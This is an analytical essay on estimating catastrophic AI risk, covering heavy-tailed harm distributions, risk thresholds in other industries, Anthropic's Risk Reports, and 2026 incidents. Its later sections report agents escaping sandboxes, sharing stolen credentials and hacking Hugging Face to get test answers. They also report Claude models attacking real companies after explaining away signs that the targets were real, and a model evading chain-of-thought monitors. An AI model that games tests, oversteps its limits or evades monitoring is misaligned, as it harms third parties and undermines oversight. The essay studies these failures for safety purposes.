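A cost-benefit test like the one for filtered vents needs a figure for the damage a measure would prevent, which AI developers don't have. Their frameworks set a minimum severity for the harms they count, but harms above that minimum could be slightly worse or a million times worse. The expected harm, which is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability, depends heavily on how quickly probability falls as the death toll rises.

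### Expected deaths above a severity floor

Suppose that a framework covers events that kill at least 1,000 people. Statisticians often describe the sizes of such events with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^a

Here x_min is the smallest death toll that counts, 1,000, and a is the tail exponent. Events at least ten times as deadly are about 32 times as rare when a is 1.5, but only about 13 times as rare when a is 1.1.

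For any exponent above 1, the mean is a × x_min/(a − 1). To find how much of it comes from events above some size u, multiply each death toll by its probability density, a × x_min^a/x^(a+1), and integrate from u upwards. The result is a × x_min^a × u^(1−a)/(a − 1). Dividing by the mean cancels most of the terms and leaves the share of expected deaths above u:

share = (u/x_min)^(1−a)

For events above 100,000 deaths, u/x_min is 100. The share is 10% (100^(−0.5)) when the exponent is 1.5 and 63% (100^(−0.1)) when it is 1.1.

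| Tail exponent | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Events above 100,000 deaths | Their share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1,900 | 11,000 | 1 in 160 | 63% |

The typical event is almost the same in both rows, so a severity floor and a few ordinary examples are a poor guide to the expected harm. Suppose a safeguard stops every attack that would kill fewer than 100,000 people but none of the larger ones. It stops more than 99% of attacks with either exponent, but it prevents 90% of the expected deaths with the higher exponent and only 37% with the lower one.

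At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The average of past events never converges, because eventually a new event is large enough to outweigh the earlier ones. Real death tolls can't exceed the world's population, so the true mean is finite, but it depends on the ceiling. With an exponent of 0.5 and a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, the mean is about 2.8 million. Lowering the ceiling to 80 million reduces the mean to about 280,000. The ceiling still matters a little at an exponent of 1.1, where a ceiling of 8 billion reduces the mean from 11,000 to 8,800.

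A short record is likely to miss the events that matter most. If the exponent is 1.1, a list of 20 events has an 88% chance of containing none above 100,000 deaths. The average of those 20 death tolls would probably be far below the true mean.

### Wars, epidemics and what is known about AI

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb estimated tail exponents for wars in 2016 and for epidemics in 2020. Their war data covered about 2,000 years, and their epidemic data covered 72 outbreaks over 2,500 years, each with at least 1,000 deaths. They transformed the death tolls to remove the ceiling set by the world's population, fitted the tail on that scale, and converted the results back. Both estimated exponents were below 1. They also estimated that the true mean death toll for wars was considerably higher than the recorded average.

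The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the epidemic data in 2021 and found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, could fit equally well. A lognormal also allows for very large events, but its mean is finite even if the death toll has no upper limit. With only 72 data points, many of them rough guesses about ancient plagues, nobody can say with confidence which distribution is right.

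The main dispute about wars is whether their pattern has changed over time. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the timing of large wars and rejected the idea that violence has declined. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård examined 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 and found signs that battle deaths had fallen, with 1950 the most likely turning point. Their model also has a power-law tail, so the two groups agree that a few wars cause most of the deaths but disagree about whether old wars are a good guide to new ones.

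Other kinds of harm have heavy tails too. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch estimated in 2007 that the distribution of deaths in terrorist attacks since 1968 had an exponent of about 1.4. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette put the exponent for the number of personal records lost in a data breach at about 0.7. The evidence for heavy tails is therefore good, but no particular exponent is well supported, and lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.1 nearly quadruples the mean.

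Nobody has data like this for frontier AI. No AI model is known to have caused an event with 1,000 deaths, so analysts cannot fit an exponent. If someone used a model to make a pathogen and started an epidemic, past epidemics would be some guide to how large it could grow, although an engineered pathogen might spread differently. Many computers run the same software, so one flaw could do damage in many places at once. Loss of control over AI has no comparable record. An exponent borrowed from wars is not a measurement of AI risk, but there is no better reason to assume that the harm stops soon after the severity floor.

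### Errors in the estimate itself

Even if analysts knew the right distribution, they could still make mistakes in estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem using the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people had feared that it might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was extremely small, and the three philosophers asked how much such a figure is worth if the argument behind it might be wrong. The total probability of the disaster is

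P = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose analysts estimate a risk at 1 in a million, but their safety argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the analysts improved the argument enough to lower their estimate to 1 in a billion, but the chance of a flaw stayed the same, the total would only fall to about 10 in a million.

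The mistake could be in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it, or in the calculation. One of the paper's examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers had assumed one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert, but it took part in the reaction, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as predicted.

Adding a second argument helps more than refining the first, as long as the two don't depend on the same assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk drops to about 1.1 in a million.

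Where similar estimates have a track record, assessors should use it to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed and the risk if it is. This answers the objection that nobody can measure either number, so a critic could choose ones large enough to make anything look dangerous. In Japan, earthquakes exceeded the design values of nuclear plants more than 70 times as often as the official return periods implied, even on a generous count. An estimate of one in a million for a new AI model has no track record, so assessors should allow for more error.

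### How far should tails rule decisions?

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman applied this kind of uncertainty to climate change in what he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so their estimates have heavy tails, and very high warming remains possible. Weitzman proved that, under certain assumptions, society should then be willing to give up almost all its current consumption to make the future slightly safer.

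Under a common assumption about risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose income has fallen to a tenth of what it was, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The expected value of an extra dollar is the sum of its values at each income level, weighted by probability. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the last, the probability shrinks faster than the value grows, and the sum is finite. If each fall is only ten times less likely, every step adds ten times as much as the one before, and the sum has no limit. The probability falls even more slowly in Weitzman's model, so the sum has no limit there either.

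The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The infinite result requires the value of a dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The same reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending to prevent any hazard with a tiny chance of wiping out consumption, and people don't behave that way. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would need several things to go wrong together, including a failure to cut emissions once the danger became clear.

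Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the mathematics of near-zero consumption, not from evidence about the climate. Weitzman accepted that a realistic calculation needs a limit on how bad outcomes can be. But he pointed out that the answer then depends on the limit, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one. The ceiling on deaths causes the same difficulty when the exponent is below 1.

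The argument about correcting course applies to some AI harms more than others. A developer can withdraw a model or tighten its filters if harm builds up over months. It can't take back stolen weights, and a pandemic might spread widely before anyone traced it to a model. Extreme outcomes should therefore count for more where a harm would be fast or irreversible. They still don't justify unlimited spending on any precaution, because the money could reduce other risks that also have extreme outcomes.

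### Limits on total risk in other industries

A regulator can limit the total risk from all accidents instead of choosing a worst case. In 1986 the NRC set safety goals for American nuclear plants. The chance that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of that person's chance of dying in all other accidents. For cancer deaths, the same 0.1% limit applies to people within ten miles, relative to their risk from all other causes of cancer. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows about 5 in 10 million a year.

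To calculate that risk, an analyst has to model how the radioactive material spreads through the air and estimate who breathes it in. The NRC usually relies on simpler measures, such as core-damage frequency, which is the combined yearly frequency of every sequence of failures that damages the core. Its target is no more than once in 10,000 years per reactor. Its usual guideline for a large early release is no more than once in 100,000 years.

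Suppose that blackouts would damage a plant's core once in 40,000 years, leaks once in 50,000 years, and floods above the design basis once in 25,000 years. Together, these would damage the core 8.5 times in 100,000 years, just within the target. Each kind of accident looks acceptable by itself, but the total leaves little room for another. The floods count in full even though they exceed the design basis. If the operator can halve the flood risk cheaply, it needn't spend more on leaks.

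The total leaves out accidents that nobody has thought of, and the worldwide rate of core melts up to 2011 was more than three times the target. The goals also measure only deaths. Fukushima Daiichi caused no early deaths from radiation, so it would barely count against the goal for early deaths, despite the mass evacuation. The NRC uses the goals to judge its own rules, so a plant that misses them isn't automatically in breach of its licence.

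Other regulators limit large accidents separately by drawing a line on a graph called an F-N curve, which shows, for each number N, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Hong Kong and the Netherlands have used such lines for sites with hazardous chemicals.

| Deaths in one accident | Hong Kong's upper limit | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
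| 100 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in a million years | Once in a billion years |

Each line sets a tail exponent. A site exactly on the Hong Kong line has an exponent of 1, so its expected deaths would be infinite if the line went on forever. Hong Kong avoids this with a ceiling, treating any accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable unless it is rarer than once in a billion years. The Dutch line has an exponent of 2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. The largest accidents therefore contribute little to total expected deaths, and there is less need for a ceiling.

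Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticised such lines in 1997 because they can lead to inconsistent decisions. A site fails if it slightly crosses the line at 100 deaths, even if it is far safer at every other point than a site that passes. A limit on expected harm would avoid this, but the regulator would then need the whole distribution of harm, including the part nobody has observed.

### Risk thresholds for AI

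A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, not a model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how other industries use them. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable for a member of the public if it is above 1 in 10,000, and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million.

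"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. To set capability thresholds this way, a company needs a risk model that traces how a capability could lead to harm.

Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its model enables an attack with at least 10,000 deaths. It estimates that 200 people a year would try, and that each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success with the model's unrestricted help. That makes an expected 0.02 attacks a year, 2,000 times the limit, so the safeguards may let through only one attempt in 2,000. If the chance of success is really 1 in 1,000, they may let through only one in 20,000. Without safeguards, the company would stay within its limit only if the model gave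 each attacker at most a 1 in 20 million chance of success.

No evaluation can measure a chance that small. A company can test whether novices complete a laboratory task more often with a model's help, but it has to guess how many people would try to attack and how often they would succeed. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

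They also warn that a strict numerical limit would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. The argument for a limit is that a company that hasn't chosen one in advance can decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and can spend heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one because it has no common measure for the two. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits, because doing so requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how to treat uncertainty about both, and how much safety should cost.

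*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, puts more emphasis on the uncertainty. It notes that estimates for rare or new catastrophes usually give a broad range, not a clear line. It recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety, comparing a model with an appropriate base case, and accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds now. In the example above, a company unsure whether the chance of success was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 would build its safeguards for 1 in 1,000.

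Raman and colleagues also define intolerable risk more broadly than the developers do. They include discrimination, economic disruption and unwelcome changes to a society's values, which may build up gradually. Their definition covers slow harms that OpenAI's criteria leave out, but it makes a single limit harder to set because there's no agreed way to add lost jobs to deaths.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes risk acceptance a separate step. For each major risk, a company that signs the safety chapter has to define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company may then go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for later gains in capability, weaknesses in its tests and failures of its safeguards.

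The margin has to cover several kinds of possible mistake in a design basis, so this step is stricter than comparing a test score with a threshold. But the code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how large the margin should be. Each company under the code justifies its own number, whereas the NRC's safety goals set one number for all operators.

### Residual risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports

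Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, the company must assess the "remaining absolute risk" after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It can't use comparisons with other developers to hide a high level of risk. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain that reasoning in the report.

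Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The most formal analysis is of misalignment, where models might, for example, sabotage safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code or copy their own weights to an outside computer. As the LessWrong essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and treats the risk from each as the product of three factors: how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

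| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to exist | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with likelihood | Low |

The missing rating matters because it is for the worst case, in which a model is severely misaligned in most situations without anyone knowing. Anthropic relies on this case being very unlikely, and says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it happens. A very low probability limits the expected harm only if the harm itself is limited. If the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, most of the risk could come from this case.

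Many of the ratings also depend on the same claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If a model could hide its behaviour well, the lack of observed sabotage would no longer be good evidence that there was none. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 100 if it's false. Even a 5% chance that it's false raises the total to about 1 in 2,000, roughly fifty times the figure if the claim is true. Because these ratings share an assumption, they could all be wrong together, just as a single flood disabled multiple generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

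Anthropic lists four limitations, and they include this one:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- They may recognise tests more often than the company believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find, and do more harm, than the company expects.

Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low", even though it judged that the argument probably still supported "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added some risk for the chance that its own argument is wrong, which is close to what Ord and his co-authors recommend.

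Nobody can say how much risk it added. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that words like "low" have no strict definition. "Low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so nobody can compare it with a risk threshold or tell later whether the estimate was any good. A number would also be a guess, but a reader could see how far it had moved since February.

Anthropic also claims that its list of eight routes to harm is sufficient. The essay on LessWrong calls the support for this unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard and these were the routes it could think of. Mowshowitz adds that the company designed its defences with those eight routes in mind, so doing well against them isn't good evidence about a ninth. TEPCO's tsunami simulations had the same weakness because they tested many variations on a fixed list of earthquake sources.

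The estimates can also be wrong for simpler reasons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The company had assumed this safeguard was fully in place when it set its February rating for weapons at "very low", which it changed to "low" in August.

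Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Although a few weeks without incident are good evidence that small harms aren't frequent, they do very little to rule out a rare large one.

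In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic didn't think they had. Two readers of the same evidence can therefore agree about the risk but disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, which is one reason to estimate both.

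The reviewers' access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reviewers with that access can check facts as well as reasoning, so they could find a missing filter that they would not discover by checking the reasoning alone.

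### From lists of controls to a required argument

Anthropic's early policies listed the controls that each safety level required. In October 2024, the company began to loosen these requirements by replacing specific measures with the outcomes they should achieve. The current policy still uses the safety levels to describe existing safeguards, but it calls for an argument about the risk from future models because Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid.

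The tests had also become less decisive. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If nobody can say precisely when a model crosses a threshold, or what it will be able to do by then, controls chosen two years earlier may not suit that model.

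An argument that the remaining risk is low also has an advantage over a list of controls for harms beyond the planned worst case. A developer could install every control on the list and still be unprepared for an attacker stronger than the one its writer had in mind. Anyone making the argument must at least say which attackers the safeguards would stop, and a reader can ask about the others.

The drawback is that a poor argument can look much like a good one. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its makers had recently completed a safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

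An Anthropic researcher explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the company doesn't call its own reports "safety cases" because in other fields the term often implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics. AI safety doesn't have such methods yet, which is a fair reason to be modest about the reports' conclusions. It's also a reason to keep some fixed requirements, because an outsider can check whether a filter runs on all traffic much more easily than whether an argument about covert capabilities is sound.

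Who judges the argument matters as much as its form. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, only if a comparison with other developers is a major part of the case. Outside review is required when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it. Anthropic says that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are good enough.

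## When AI developers met events their frameworks had not planned for

The events of 2026 gave the first real evidence of how AI safety frameworks perform under strain. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and weeks later OpenAI couldn't rule out that a new model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic found that its models had attacked real companies during tests, and in November it announced it had met its threshold for automated research.

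### Three kinds of event

A model can cross a capability threshold that the developer described in advance, just as a river can reach the level at which operators close a flood barrier. A safeguard can fail in a scenario the developer planned for, as some floodwalls in New Orleans did when they gave way before the water reached their tops. An event can also fall outside the threat models because it is more severe than they allow for or unlike anything anyone had described.

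Each calls for a different response. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it has prepared. When a safeguard fails, the developer repairs the fault and looks for the same weakness elsewhere. Only an event outside the threat models shows that the plan covered too little. A developer that mistakes a failed safeguard for an unforeseeable event may rewrite its policy without repairing the fault, while one that makes the opposite mistake will fix the fault but keep a threat model that is too narrow.

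The fairest way to classify an event is to compare it with the framework in force at the time, since almost anything looks foreseeable afterwards. The amount of damage doesn't determine whether the framework had planned for the event. None of these events came near OpenAI's minimum for severe harm.

| Event | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Failed safeguard, with one element outside the threat models | The framework named models that get past their controls, but not separate test runs that work together |
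| Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level | Threshold crossed as foreseen | OpenAI had defined the level in advance, though not the safeguards for it |
| Anthropic's models attack real companies | Failed safeguard | A test environment was connected to the internet by mistake |
| Anthropic meets its automated-research threshold | Foreseen threshold, declared early | Anthropic relied on expected progress, not on a model it had observed |

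### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring a model to find and exploit a flaw in a program. The models worked as agents that could run code and use software tools over many steps. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Some agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

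OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave notes for one another on a shared internal service and reach the internet; an OpenAI team sees some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
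| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the service; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents find new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet, then break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it informs Hugging Face and makes its own role public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also read 956 secrets stored by OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

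Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version didn't, so the intrusion didn't help them.

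### What OpenAI was and wasn't monitoring

OpenAI already had a system that could have raised the alarm, but it didn't cover the ExploitGym tests. The system uses AI to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts, for signs of misconduct. Before July it covered many of the largest runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) and most of the coding agents that staff used.

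According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in August that the company had underestimated what the model could do, and added that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". The model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, comparable in scale to the released GPT-5.6 Sol.

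OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate favours the monitor, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June a staff member chose not to act on one. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

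The tests also ran without the protections that OpenAI puts around its public products. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround the public version cut the rate at which a model attacked outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left such protections off because its Preparedness Framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. Measuring the danger therefore required running the model in a more dangerous state. The Chernobyl accident also began during a safety test, for which the operators had disabled some of the reactor's protections.

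### Why this was mostly a failed safeguard

OpenAI had described the central danger, an agent escaping from its sandbox, 15 months earlier. In version 2 of its framework, it warned that models with High cyber capability, the level below Critical, could bypass "sandboxing or monitoring" and so weaken its control over every other risk. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, also lists loss of control among its risks.

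OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining flaws that nobody had known about. The event was beyond the design basis in the sandbox's own specification, because its builders had planned for a weaker attacker. But OpenAI should have expected models with this ability under the framework, so a sandbox built for weaker ones was already out of date.

The framework's scope left a second gap. It covers models that OpenAI plans to release and significant agents that it uses internally, but models still in development only if OpenAI forecasts that they could pose a severe risk. At the High level, its safeguards against misaligned models apply to "large-scale internal deployment", which doesn't obviously include testing a prototype. Whether the prototype got the stronger protection therefore depended on a forecast of its abilities, and that forecast was too low.

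The framework didn't foresee that agents meant to work alone would cooperate. They divided up the work, shared stolen credentials and picked up where others had stopped. A few refused to take part, and one noted that the others were doing something "clearly unethical", but the intrusion continued because other agents carried on. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation, and says organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction.

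By July, though, people at OpenAI had seen the cooperation. A team had noticed the notes more than six weeks before the breach, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know how significant the notes were. The new evidence hadn't reached the people who could act on it. Similarly, TEPCO's higher tsunami estimates never changed the design value at Fukushima.

OpenAI also describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This makes the combination sound less likely than it was, because the three were connected. OpenAI's data suggest that agents became more likely to join in as tasks got harder and as they spent longer reasoning. Multiplying three small probabilities together as if they were independent would repeat the mistake at Blayais, where planners left out the waves that came with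 the storm surge.

Training made the behaviour more likely too. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings, and that this became more common during a run that contributed to the prototype. The prototype had also trained while the first set of notes was in place. The sandbox and the model's own restraint were meant to be separate layers of protection, but the same flaw in the shared service had weakened both.

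Outsiders have reviewed only part of what happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, for an independent analysis, but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the signs in May, the alert in June and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical essay on LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for omitting its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot judge whether the decision on 27 June was careless or reasonable given what the staff knew.

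### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model in development that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's framework, such a model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

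OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the test material might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke through the protections of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

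OpenAI had defined this threshold in advance and noticed before release that the model had reached it. But the framework contained almost nothing about what should happen next. It lists example safeguards for High capability over several pages, while its only instruction for Critical cyber capability is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

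| What version 2 of the framework says | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until a Critical standard exists | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules and continued work that did; paused some training for two weeks; held its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Isolated test systems more strictly, encrypted copies of the model and monitored all its use of tools |
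| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Kept version 2 and promised to revise it |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Judged the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI says in its September post that it began the pause after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems, so the pause wasn't simply the halt that the framework prescribes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

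OpenAI's new monitoring checks the internal activity of its most capable models at every token, a small unit of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% on average to the computing power the models use.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on what counts as a halt. The company can argue that the instruction was conditional. It wrote stricter rules in August, stopped the work that broke them and let the rest continue, and it didn't formally place Astra at Critical until September. But the framework calls for extra safeguards as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and some Astra work continued while the company was still developing those safeguards. The closest thing to a published Critical standard is a short passage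 in the September post, which OpenAI published four days after restarting its largest run. The passage requires safeguards that robustly stop malicious users and quickly contain a misaligned model.

OpenAI's approach was probably safer than ignoring the threshold and less strict than a plain reading of "halt" would require. An outsider can't be more exact because the framework never defined the standard that would end the halt. OpenAI had some warning that it would need such a standard, since it had released its first model with High cyber capability in February, about six months before the Astra notice.

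The safeguards improved. On a set of attempted jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Public users also face filters that this test left out, so their real success rate should be lower.

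OpenAI also gave both models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation that included tempting targets. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned in a later correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

The most worrying result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is that Astra controls what appears in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal misconduct there. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thus came to rely more on reading chains of thought with a model whose chain of thought is a less reliable guide. The results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide, and Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor overall. Still, the two main defences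 could weaken together, since a model that became misaligned might also be able to conceal it.

OpenAI had not published its promised new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company contains and monitors models but doesn't replace the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports a claim in the *Financial Times* that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies.

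### Anthropic's models attack real companies

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have had internet access. That search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, dating from January. It then ran automated scans over about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

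All four happened in exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection and asked it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Someone had set up the environment wrongly, and the connection was real. In September, Anthropic reported how the models in the first three cases responded:

- *Claude Mythos 5* uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
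- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised that its target was a real company. It attacked anyway, because the company shared a name with the fictional target.
- *An internal research model* concluded that it was working on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it recognised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their environment was simulated. By September, it thought that account was too generous. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more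 likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that would have required them to stop, and had pursued the task recklessly.

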